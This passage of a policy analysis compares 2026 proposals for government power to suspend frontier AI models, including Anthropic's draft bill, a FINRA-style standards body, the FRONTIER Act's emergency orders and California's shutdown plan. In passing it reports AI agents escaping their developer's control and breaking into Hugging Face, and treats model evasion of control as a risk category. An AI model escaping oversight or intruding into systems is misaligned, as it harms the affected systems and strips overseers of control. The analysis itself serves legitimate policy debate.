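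The FAA had also relied on Boeing to do much of the certification. American law lets the agency delegate this work to a manufacturer's employees, who examine the design on the agency's behalf while the manufacturer pays them. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and the FAA's engineers did not fully understand the change when they assessed the design. In 2020 Congress tightened the system, partly by requiring the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it.

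Amodei would accept testing by either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Outside evaluators would probably be more independent than Boeing's employees were, since they would not work for the developer. But a lack of information also contributed to the MCAS failure. Even an honest evaluator can miss a late change if nobody explains it, and developers often adjust a model and its safeguards until shortly before release. A rule requiring developers to send significant late changes back to the evaluator would matter as much as a rule about who pays the evaluator.

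The comparison with aviation fails in two respects. Aviation engineers have spent decades turning accidents into detailed standards, and they can calculate the load a wing must bear, but nobody has a comparable standard for how much help with a virus is too much for a model to give. A long suspension would also do more lasting commercial damage to a model than to an aircraft. The Boeing 737 MAX returned to service after twenty months on the ground, whereas a frontier model would have little commercial value left after twenty months offline.

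### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, and industry would provide most of its funding. Any model that scored highly enough on a set of benchmarks would count as frontier-class, wherever its developer was based and whether or not the developer published the weights.

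At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them "to be deployed in the US market". This requirement for pre-release approval is stricter than anything in Anthropic's framework. Hassabis also thought the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the risks became serious enough.

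The heads of rival companies Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day, according to the South African news site TechCentral. OpenAI's support is a little surprising, because six weeks earlier the company had proposed an evaluator that could never block a release. Sam Altman may have changed his mind, or he may have mainly been endorsing the voluntary stage.

The voluntary stage would do little in a dispute. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, noted that international standards bodies in finance worked because countries faced consequences for ignoring them. In his view, voluntary compliance means that "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". Hassabis wanted the compulsory stage to follow quickly, but he did not explain who would decide that the tests were good enough or who would stop a developer that released a failed model anyway.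 Chinese developers would be especially hard to stop, because an American body could keep their chatbots out of American app stores but could not recall weights they had published.

The plan also leaves the government's other powers in place. TechCentral pointed out that a published test and a managed process for repairs would have made the Fable 5 dispute more predictable, but that an administration that disliked the result could still have used export controls.

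### What FINRA can do to one firm

FINRA writes rules for brokers, licenses them, watches the markets for manipulation and funds itself through fees from its member firms, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). It can demand a firm's records and question its staff, and can suspend people who refuse to answer. If it finds a violation, it can censure, fine, suspend or expel the firm. Expulsion usually ends the business, because federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities with the public to belong to FINRA.

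FINRA can also act before it has finished a case. If a firm appears to be defrauding customers or misusing their money, FINRA can ask a hearing panel for a temporary cease-and-desist order. The hearing is normally held within fifteen days, which is fast for American regulation but too slow for a release due in three days.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA. It approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties, and a firm that loses at the SEC can go to a federal appeals court. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the SEC would also oversee the new AI body. Fortune describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to such organisations, but the commodities regulator supervises a similar one for futures trading. Neither agency has much experience of biological weapons, so Congress would do better to choose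 a supervisor with that experience.

The Constitution may also require a government agency to supervise a private AI standards body. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because that would let a private body use government power unchecked. The ruling may not apply to blocking one model, which is less severe than closing a company. Still, a private body's order to stop a release overnight would be less open to legal challenge if a public official had to confirm it.

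Courts have sometimes shielded SEC-supervised conduct from antitrust lawsuits, so a standards body with a statute and a public supervisor could coordinate a delay with less legal risk than developers face when they agree on one privately. The White House accord lacks this advantage.

The analogy with FINRA is weakest on the number of members. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it can expel one without much effect on its income or the market. A frontier AI body might have only five or six important members, each paying a large share of the budget, and it would need their help to design the first tests. Even with its broad membership, FINRA missed chances to investigate Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud, according to a review it commissioned in 2009. An AI body would at least need fixed fees that no member could withhold in protest at a bad result.

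### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic sent a small number of congressional offices a draft bill called the AEGIS Act, dated 29 September 2026. Politico obtained a copy and reported on it on 16 October. In November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described it as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. Outsiders therefore know its details mostly from press reports.

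Anthropic has reportedly proposed a bill that would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a "foreseeable, imminent" risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. This account comes from CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which carried Reuters' summary of a Politico article.

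The procedure would have several steps:

1. An independent evaluator, registered with the Commerce Department, assesses the developer and its models. The developer may pay the evaluator as long as the fee does not depend on the result.
2. If the evaluator finds an imminent risk of one of the listed kinds, it reports this to the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.
3. The department decides whether it agrees. The commerce secretary must approve any request for a suspension in writing.
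4. A judge of the US District Court for the District of Columbia decides whether to suspend the model.

No other federal department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. Commerce could not do so alone either, as Business Today stressed. If courts treated an export licence requirement as a suspension, the draft would prevent a repeat of the Fable 5 order.

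Using one court would let judges who already hear many cases against federal agencies build experience with frontier models, and would prevent either side from picking a friendlier judge elsewhere in the country. But a judge couldn't test the model independently, and would have to choose between the evaluator's account and the developer's within days. The draft would work much better if the court could appoint its own technical expert.

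### How the draft differs from the June framework

An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents the framework's proposals. The outline is the same, but the reported text is narrower.

In June, Anthropic had already recommended the definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53, a California law that uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, so these figures are not the main change. The News International reported that the thresholds had struck journalists as high, and Baker Botts observed that no recent incident at a leading developer had come close to them. The government could still act before such harm occurred, because the test concerns what a model might do.

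The word "imminent" is a bigger obstacle. The framework had set the standard at "significant risk" and used imminence only to decide whether the agency could act before a court ruled. A person who gets help with a biological weapon from a chatbot may still need months to obtain materials and grow the virus. A developer's lawyers could argue that such a distant danger is serious but not imminent. The government would answer that the release itself is imminent and that nobody can undo the help afterwards, particularly if the developer publishes the weights. The government has the better argument, but the text should resolve the question explicitly. Congress could replace "imminent" with a requirement that delay would make the harm substantially harder to prevent.

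The reported list of risks also no longer includes automated AI research, which the framework covered only where it could worsen the other three risks. The loss of the grounds concerning evaluation matters more. Under the June terms, an agency could have sought to hold back a developer's next model because the evaluator had been unqualified or had lacked access. If the government may now block a model only because of an imminent catastrophe, a developer could weaken the case against its model by giving the evaluator too little time to find evidence of one. Fines might deter that, but a delayed release would cost the developer much more than a fine.

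None of the press accounts mentions the provisional remedy either, so the department might have to wait for the judge even in an emergency. A judge can quickly issue a temporary restraining order under ordinary federal procedure, unless the bill rules that out.

The draft also guards against wrongful orders more carefully than against wrongful inaction. A commerce secretary could refuse to act against a company with allies in the White House, and no other federal agency could step in. The framework required the agency to treat developers consistently, but such a rule is hard to enforce against an official who does nothing. The draft could require the secretary to give Congress written reasons for rejecting an evaluator's warning.

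### State laws and Cimino's reply

Much of the criticism concerned state law. The draft would override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Business Today. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had opposed any override of state law unless Congress passed a federal law at least as strong as the framework. If the draft is weaker than the framework, Anthropic has not kept to that condition.

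Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered critics of the company's draft bill after it leaked. His reply appears in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, in the newsletter thezvi. He wrote that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted and that some members of Congress would not support a bill that left state regulation untouched. The draft would let states keep their laws on child protection and whistleblowers, and their common law on liability. He promised to make it clearer that states could also set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.

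Cimino said the blocking power is meant to let Commerce ask a court to stop a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards", based on an independent evaluator's assessment. This test is much better than the one in the press reports because it has no imminence requirement. If Anthropic wants this test, it should put it in the bill.

thezvi was not satisfied. The newsletter accepted that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, which need not be its ideal law. But it concluded that Anthropic seemed content with a compromise that the newsletter considered unacceptable. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was kinder. He called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other developers had done, though he also thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, its rival in the House.

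Overriding state law before the federal system works could leave no regulator in charge. Khan raised this concern about OpenAI's blueprint, which would also replace state rules on frontier safety. California's SB 53 is already in force, but the evaluation methods and qualified assessors that a federal law would rely on barely exist. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping state rules in force until federal evaluators start work.

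The override has also become harder to pass. Democrats, who have largely resisted weakening state AI laws, won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). President Trump can still veto their bills. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects support from both parties for some rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing uncertain.

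### A regulated company writing its own test

The News International also pointed out that Anthropic's draft would regulate Anthropic itself. The company has an interest in the result. Requiring the Commerce Department to go to a judge would help protect Anthropic from another order like the one in June, and a threshold based on imminence would rarely stop its models. Its rivals have interests too. OpenAI's plan would leave OpenAI in charge of its own releases, and Hassabis's plan would give large developers a role in designing the first tests.

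This is a good reason to read the proposals sceptically, but it doesn't show that any clause is wrong. Developers know things about testing that legislators need to know, and a limit on arbitrary orders would protect every developer, including Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic has also proposed fines that rise with its own worldwide revenue, which suggests that escaping regulation is not its only aim.

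Khan points out that whoever designs the measurements decides in practice which models count as dangerous, however neutral the statute is. Congress can rewrite a suspicious clause before it passes a bill, but it will scrutinize a benchmark much less when an agency adopts it two years later. She proposes letting developers contribute while a public body publishes the methods, has outsiders check them and makes the final decisions. All three companies' plans need this protection, especially the plan for an industry-funded body.

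### Three days under each plan

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would probably have finished evaluating the model in the hypothetical case before the outside tester reported the bypass. The tester could send its findings to CAISI, which could repeat the test and advise the developer to wait. The developer could publish that advice with a rebuttal and still release the model on time. If the model later helped somebody carry out an attack, the victims' lawyers could use the exchange.

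Under Anthropic's June framework, the agency's power to act would depend on the tester's status. If the tester is the developer's official evaluator and concludes that the risk is significant, the agency has a ground to sue and could seek a provisional remedy before the third day. A judge would still have to accept that a ground written for models "as deployed" applies to an unreleased one. If the tester is an unconnected researcher, the agency can't rely on the report or on its own tests. It would have to persuade the official evaluator to look again, and the developer would have a strong incentive to delay access.

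Anthropic's draft bill has the same problem with unconnected testers, and its timetable is worse. A registered evaluator that completed its assessment today would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, so it could legally wait until the moment of release. If it reported immediately, there would be three days for the department to study the finding, the secretary to sign and the judge to rule, which is possible if everyone is ready. The developer would argue that the bypass is narrow and that any attack is months away, and it might win under the reported wording.

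The body Hassabis proposed would have had the model for up to 30 days. In the voluntary stage, it could only ask the developer to wait. In the compulsory stage, if the model had not yet passed, the body could withhold approval while it checked the report, and the developer could not lawfully release the model in the United States. If the model had already passed, Hassabis's plan provides no way to withdraw the pass.

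## Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the secretary of commerce halt a model immediately, and the developer might have to wait 45 days before it could bring an ordinary challenge in court. Anthropic's draft bill, by contrast, would require the Commerce Department to persuade a judge before suspending a model. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and computer engineer, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* on 23 July 2026. This was two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face and about three weeks after Claude Fable 5 returned to the market.

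The bill grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that the same two members published in June. That draft also covered research funding, school curricula and job training, and would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The two members therefore split it up. The June version would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to undergo audits twice a year and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The July bill extended basic duties to every developer of a frontier model, shortened the main reporting deadline to 72 hours and added the emergency power in section 8.

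### What the secretary must find

The secretary may suspend or restrict a model if its development, deployment or internal use presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come about in one of three ways:

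- The model gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available.
- The model acts without meaningful human oversight, and its conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Under Anthropic's draft, as reported, a developer could argue that an attack still months away is not imminent. The FRONTIER Act requires the risk to be imminent, not the attack. The government could therefore argue that a model that could help someone start work on a virus tomorrow poses a present risk, even if the virus takes a year to make. The developer could reply that this would make almost every catastrophic risk "present" and the word "imminent" pointless. The government's reading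 fits the definition better, but one more sentence in the bill could resolve the dispute.

The bill is also unclear about whether a developer can argue that other models already give the same help, which was Anthropic's main defence of Fable 5. It excludes information that the public can get in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model), so a developer could cite a textbook but not a rival's chatbot. However, the first item on the list covers only help that is "not publicly available", and the developer could argue that help from a rival's chatbot is publicly available. If that argument succeeded, the first company to release a dangerous capability would make it harder to stop others from releasing it.

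### Partial orders, copies and successors

An order can cover internal use as well as release, so the secretary could halt the use of an unreleased model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. It can also cover development, but the bill defines a frontier model by the computing power already used to train it, so a training run that has not yet passed 10^26 operations appears to be exempt.

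The secretary can restrict part of a model's use instead of stopping all of it. An order might apply to certain users, purposes or means of access, or only while a particular safeguard is missing. With this power, Commerce could have restricted only Fable 5's cybersecurity work in June. But the bill doesn't require the secretary to choose the narrowest order that would work, and it probably should.

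Section 8 also deals with a developer that trains a suspended model slightly further and renames it. Unless the order provides otherwise, it covers every model made by modifying the original's weights. It also covers later models that learn in substantial part from the original's outputs. Developers often use one model to help train the next, so an order against one product could delay its successor. A repaired version would normally remain suspended until the secretary lifted the order.

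An order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts in concert with them. It does not bind someone who already downloaded published weights and runs them independently, but it can stop the developer from distributing more copies.

### Forty-five days without ordinary court review

The first order is always provisional. The secretary can issue it after a preliminary determination that the risk exists, without completing a technical assessment. He must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem and respond. If the danger is too immediate for that, he can act without notice but must explain why in writing.

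Suppose he serves a provisional order on day 0. The developer has until day 10 to ask for an expedited hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of receiving the request. The order lapses on day 45 or seven days after that decision, whichever comes first, unless he issues a final order before then. A final order lasts 90 days. If the secretary uses all the time available, the dates are:

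| | Hearing requested on day 0 | Hearing requested on day 10 | No hearing requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary's decision | Day 30 | Day 40 | None |
| Provisional order lapses | Day 37 | Day 45 | Day 45 |
| First final order lapses | Day 127 | Day 135 | Day 135 |

If the developer requests a hearing on day 10, the seven-day rule would end the order on day 47, so the 45-day limit applies instead. If it doesn't request a hearing, the secretary could issue a final order as early as day 11. That might get the developer into court sooner, but the developer can't force the secretary to act that quickly.

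Once a developer has asked for a hearing, the secretary can't issue a final order until he has decided the case, and he can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. So if he misses his deadline, the model can return on day 45.

At the hearing, the secretary must show the developer the information he relied on and prove that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define this phrase, but in federal procurement rules on suspending contractors it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a fairly low standard. The secretary himself judges whether he has met the standard, although he may appoint somebody else to run the hearing.

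Until there is a final order, no court can hear an ordinary objection, such as that the evidence is weak or that the secretary has misread the statute. If the secretary lets the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, the developer appears to have no ordinary route to court. The secretary could therefore keep a harmless model off the market for more than six weeks without having to defend the decision to a judge. By comparison, a restraining order that a federal judge issues without hearing the other side normally lasts no more than 14 days unless it is extended.

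The developer can immediately bring one kind of claim, because the bill preserves the courts' power to hear claims that section 8 itself, or the secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. The developer could argue that the power restricts speech or denies due process. It is less clear whether it could immediately argue that a particular order was retaliation for its political views, because it would be challenging the secretary's motive rather than the section. Anthropic might well have wanted to make that claim in June. Whether the Constitution allows Congress to delay the other claims is a separate question.

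### Final orders, repairs and penalties

Before issuing a final order, the secretary must make a full finding with written facts and reasons. If the department has published methods for judging the risk, he must apply them and include the results. He must consult a new under secretary for AI security but can overrule that official.

The developer can then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a timetable within ten days. If an order became final on day 45, the court might not set a timetable until day 55, and the model would stay suspended in the meantime. The judge can lift the order only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, so an order can survive even if the judge would have decided differently. The bill applies the same condition to a temporary stay, whereas judges can usually grant one to a party that will probably win.

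The secretary can renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, with no limit on the number of renewals. Each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. With two renewals, a model could be offline for a total of 315 days.

Every order must state the conditions for lifting it and any repair that would remove the danger. The secretary must rescind the order if the developer meets those conditions or the risk has otherwise passed. The developer can ask for this at any time and must get an answer within 14 days, which is faster than the hearing. These provisions supply much of what Perez found missing from AI law, namely a repair and a conditional return, neither of which was in the June order against Fable 5.

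Congress's commerce and judiciary committees would receive every order within three days. The secretary would have to publish final orders, but not provisional ones. A developer could publish a provisional order, but the public should not have to rely on the suspended company to learn the government's reasons.

A developer that disobeys an order would face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. Ignoring one provisional order for 45 days could therefore cost it up to $450 million. A very rich company might consider paying that, so the criminal penalty may matter more. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order, or directs someone else to, could go to prison for up to ten years.

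### Binding the President

The exclusivity clause makes section 8 the only way for any federal department or official, "including the President", to limit a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. No other statute can authorise such action unless it expressly refers to section 8. If officials try to do so by other means, the developer can go to court without waiting for a final order.

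This clause might not have prevented the Fable 5 episode, though it looks like a direct answer to it. It applies only if catastrophic risk was at least a substantial part of the government's reason. Reuters reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, justified the June order by citing the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. He could send the same letter again and deny that he feared a catastrophe. Anthropic would then have to prove otherwise, perhaps by using officials' remarks to reporters.

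This gives officials an odd incentive to understate the danger, because an official who thinks a model is about to cause a catastrophe must follow the strict procedure but would keep every other power by claiming a smaller worry. The clause would also do nothing about the threat by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official, to use export controls against companies that do not cooperate, and it would do little about informal pressure, such as the White House's refusal to let Anthropic widen access to Mythos.

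Congress could require any agency that takes a frontier model off the market to give written reasons and a date for review, whatever law the agency uses. This would be more practical than widening the clause to cover every government restriction on a frontier model, which would also block ordinary export controls and court orders against fraud.

The clause might be too strong in an emergency. If agents were attacking a hospital network from a developer's servers, the FBI might want to disconnect those servers at once, but the developer could argue that only the commerce secretary may restrict its use of the model. The bill should expressly exempt action to stop a crime or cyberattack in progress.

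### What auditors can require before an emergency

Most supervision under the bill would happen without emergency orders. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on a new model by the time it is released. The developer would also have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had happened. Loss of control over a model counts as such an incident even if nobody is hurt, but the bill does not define "loss of control". If the term includes agents that reach the internet without permission, OpenAI would have had to report what its staff noticed in late May, long before the attack on Hugging Face.

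A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year. The attorney general could seek an injunction to make the developer comply, so a court could stop a release if the framework ruled out releasing models above some level of risk. This would give legal force to promises like the ones companies made in Seoul. But a developer could loosen its framework just before a release and would have 30 days to explain the change. The under secretary would need to set strict minimum requirements to prevent this.

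The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would face continuous assessment by a licensed evaluator. Probably about five companies qualify. The evaluator could see unredacted records and systems. It would report at least every six months and could recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the evaluator would have another seven to judge it. The under secretary could order an extra assessment at any time.

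However, the bill never clearly requires the developer to make the corrections. It fines developers for failing to submit a response, but apparently not for submitting a bad one. The under secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which could solve this problem. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent evaluation and supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. Fathom is right, because an order to repair a specific weakness before the next release would be much milder than a suspension, and the secretary could use it on weaker evidence.

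The department would also have little power to investigate on its own. It could demand the evaluators' full reports and supporting material, but the bill would not let it subpoena a developer's other documents, enter the developer's premises or test its models. The European Commission has stronger investigative powers. An evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours, but this duty would apply only to evaluators of the largest developers. The secretary would not have to act on the warning or explain a decision not to.

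The emergency power would apply as soon as the bill became law, but the largest developers would not need an evaluator until at least a year after the department licensed the first suitable one. For the first year or two, the secretary would therefore make emergency decisions without the bill's main source of evidence.

### Would a state shutdown order survive?

Section 9 would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. Those areas do not include the power to shut down a dangerous model. The exclusivity clause binds only federal officials, so a state that gave its governor or a court that power would have a good argument that the bill does not preempt the state's law.

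Section 9 treats a requirement for outside approval before release as a kind of auditing, so a state probably could not impose one. It also blocks states from demanding access to a model for an outside assessment. A state might therefore still have the power to stop a model but be unable to tell when it should. State attorneys general could partly solve this problem by signing up to receive the federal reports.

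A developer could reply that section 9 suggests Congress wanted releases to be a federal matter, because it preserves state rules on how people use AI only if those rules place no obligations on developers concerning a model's "development, training, evaluation, or release". The developer could also argue that a state order interferes with the federal system, especially if the secretary had examined the same model and declined to act. The state has the better reading of the text, because Congress listed three subjects and left shutdowns out. But leaving the question to a court during an emergency would be risky, and Congress could settle it by adding one sentence to section 9.

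Overriding state law has caused more opposition than the emergency power. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a second attempt in that year's defence bill also failed. The June 2026 draft proposed a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would use it to challenge state protections in court. The July 2026 bill would permanently override a narrower set of state rules.

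Supporters want to avoid conflicting state requirements. This is reasonable for reporting forms and audit standards, because preparing the same report in several formats does little to improve safety. But the override of state rules would take effect as soon as the bill became law, while the main federal duties would begin a year or more later. States should keep enforcing their own rules until the federal ones work.

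### The Hawley-Blumenthal alternative

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Energy Department run a testing programme for the most advanced models. Developers would have to take part and hand over information on request. A developer that did not comply could not release its model, and violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

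The Energy Department's testing differs from pre-release approval because a developer has to take part but does not have to pass. A company could therefore release a model with terrible results if it cooperated fully, but could not release a safe one if its paperwork was incomplete. The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary stop a dangerous model but provides few ways to make the developer reveal the danger. A combined law could use the Energy Department's test results as evidence for emergency orders. The department's national laboratories also have long experience with weapons risks, which the Commerce Department largely lacks.

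Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on their AI bill. Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to maintain a way to suspend or shut down their advanced systems. This would complement either approach, since an emergency order is of little use if the company can't carry it out.

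### One secretary's judgement

Critics of government control can reasonably object that the bill gives this power to a political appointee. Lutnick, who sent the Fable 5 letter, would be the first to hold it. The under secretary who advises him would owe him the job, because the secretary appoints that official without a Senate vote.

The bill would still restrain the secretary more than the law he used in June. He would have to identify the danger, state the conditions for the model's return, disclose his evidence at a hearing and make a new finding to keep the model offline after each deadline. These protections are real, but a written reason is a weak check while no judge can review it, and 45 days is a long time in the life of a frontier model. Congress could let the secretary keep the power to act immediately and allow the developer to ask a judge for a stay after a week or two. The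 government would need a credible case by then, which seems fair if it has already taken a company's product offline.

President Trump opposes any new legislation. On 14 September he said that existing powers were adequate, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), and he wrote the same day that strong regulation would drive AI companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy". The government stopped Fable 5 with its existing powers, but the way it used them in June is more a reason to pass a proper statute than to reject one.

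### Where the bills stand

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, but by the start of December the House had not voted and Trahan was rewriting the bill. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to help build new models.

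Senate Majority Leader John Thune worked on a separate bill with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Reuters reported in September that they were discussing a duty of care, which would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could demand proof of those steps and send government auditors to test models. The senators were also considering a role for federal courts in blocking unsafe models and a provision to override some state laws.

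Gold (2026) reported on 10 September, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that senators might introduce a bill within a week. By the end of the month the talks had stalled. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. The three senators are not known to have published a text by early December, so it is unclear how their blocking power would work.

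Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January will have to start again. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. To override a veto, they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if every member voted. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that they might get some help from sceptical Republicans, but describes the effort as difficult. The preemption of state law is the obvious subject for a bargain, because the companies want one national standard and Trahan's changes would remove much of it.

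### Three days under section 8

In the hypothetical case, the outside tester could send the report to the Commerce Department, but nothing would guarantee a reply. The bill's public reporting channel covers incidents such as stolen weights or loss of control, not a bypass of the safeguards. If the tester is the developer's licensed evaluator and believes a catastrophe is imminent, it must refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours, so it could lawfully send its warning just as the developer released the model.

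If the secretary took the report seriously on the first day, he would have time to serve a provisional order before the release. The bill sets no minimum notice period, so he could first give the developer until the next evening to fix the bypass or explain why it was harmless. A narrow order might allow the release only if the developer blocked biology questions or limited access to approved users. Unlike an export-control letter, the order would protect against misuse by Americans as well as foreigners.

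The developer would argue that the bypass gave no more help than the public can already get and that no attack was imminent. It could ask the secretary to rescind the order and get an answer within 14 days. If he refused, it could lose up to 45 days before an ordinary court challenge, and the bill offers no compensation if the tester turns out to be wrong.

If the secretary refused to act, no other federal official could stop the release on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The tester would have to find a state with the power to stop the release.

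## California's proposed emergency shutdown order

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report by California's Government Operations Agency, proposes that state officials should be able to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous AI model without asking a court first. The agency wrote the report with advice from four outside experts, and Governor Gavin Newsom unveiled it on 18 November 2026. Two years earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have let a court block a dangerous release. The state laws that followed mostly require developers to publish information and report accidents.

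### What state law allows so far

SB 1047 would have required outside safety audits, a "kill switch" and clearer legal liability, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Developers would have needed the switch in place before training began. It would have needed to stop the training run and every copy of the model under the developer's control, but not copies that others had downloaded. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a violation posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction to block a release before any harm occurred.

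Newsom called the bill "well-intentioned" but not the "best approach to protecting the public", according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. He objected that it regulated the largest models regardless of how people used them. Other critics feared that it would discourage developers from publishing their models' weights.

Newsom signed the compromise, SB 53, in 2025. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, and all frontier developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from the large developers, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). SB 53 does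 not expressly authorize anyone to stop a release.

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, may be able to obtain a shutdown order indirectly through the Unfair Competition Law, which he is already using against OpenAI. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. If a developer's framework ruled out releasing a model with a known bypass of its biological safeguards, he could argue that the release would be an unlawful business practice. But developers write these frameworks themselves and can avoid making such a specific promise.

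New York's RAISE Act originally went further. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the attorney general could have asked a court to enforce the ban. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to SB 53. It takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which adds annual audits. An audit might uncover a dangerous weakness, but it does not stop a release by itself, and it could easily miss a model released between audits. Only the vetoed SB 1047 and the abandoned text of the RAISE Act would clearly have let a court block a dangerous release.

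### When officials could step in

California's plan would let officials act against an imminent threat of catastrophic harm or a serious risk that people will lose control of a model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. SB 53 already defines catastrophic risk, using much the same thresholds as the federal bills. The loss-of-control trigger makes the power broader than the FRONTIER Act's, which covers loss of control only if it could foreseeably lead to harm on that scale. OpenAI's agents, for example, had plainly escaped the company's control when they broke into Hugging Face in July, but they hurt nobody.

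The plan is less clear about how much evidence officials would need. UA.News, relaying a report by the Turkish agency Anadolu, gives the standard as "compelling evidence", while other coverage quotes the weaker phrase "credible reason". A single tester's report could easily be a credible reason, especially if the tester had recorded the model's answers, but it would seldom be compelling evidence while the developer's specialists disputed it. The weaker standard suits an order that lasts a few days, but officials should need stronger evidence to keep a model offline for a month.

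The developer would have the first duty to contain the danger, and the state could intervene only if the developer "cannot or will not" do so (Saxena, 2026, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). A developer that refuses to act may obey a legal order, but an order achieves little if the developer can no longer switch its model off. Officials would then need help from whoever runs the computers.

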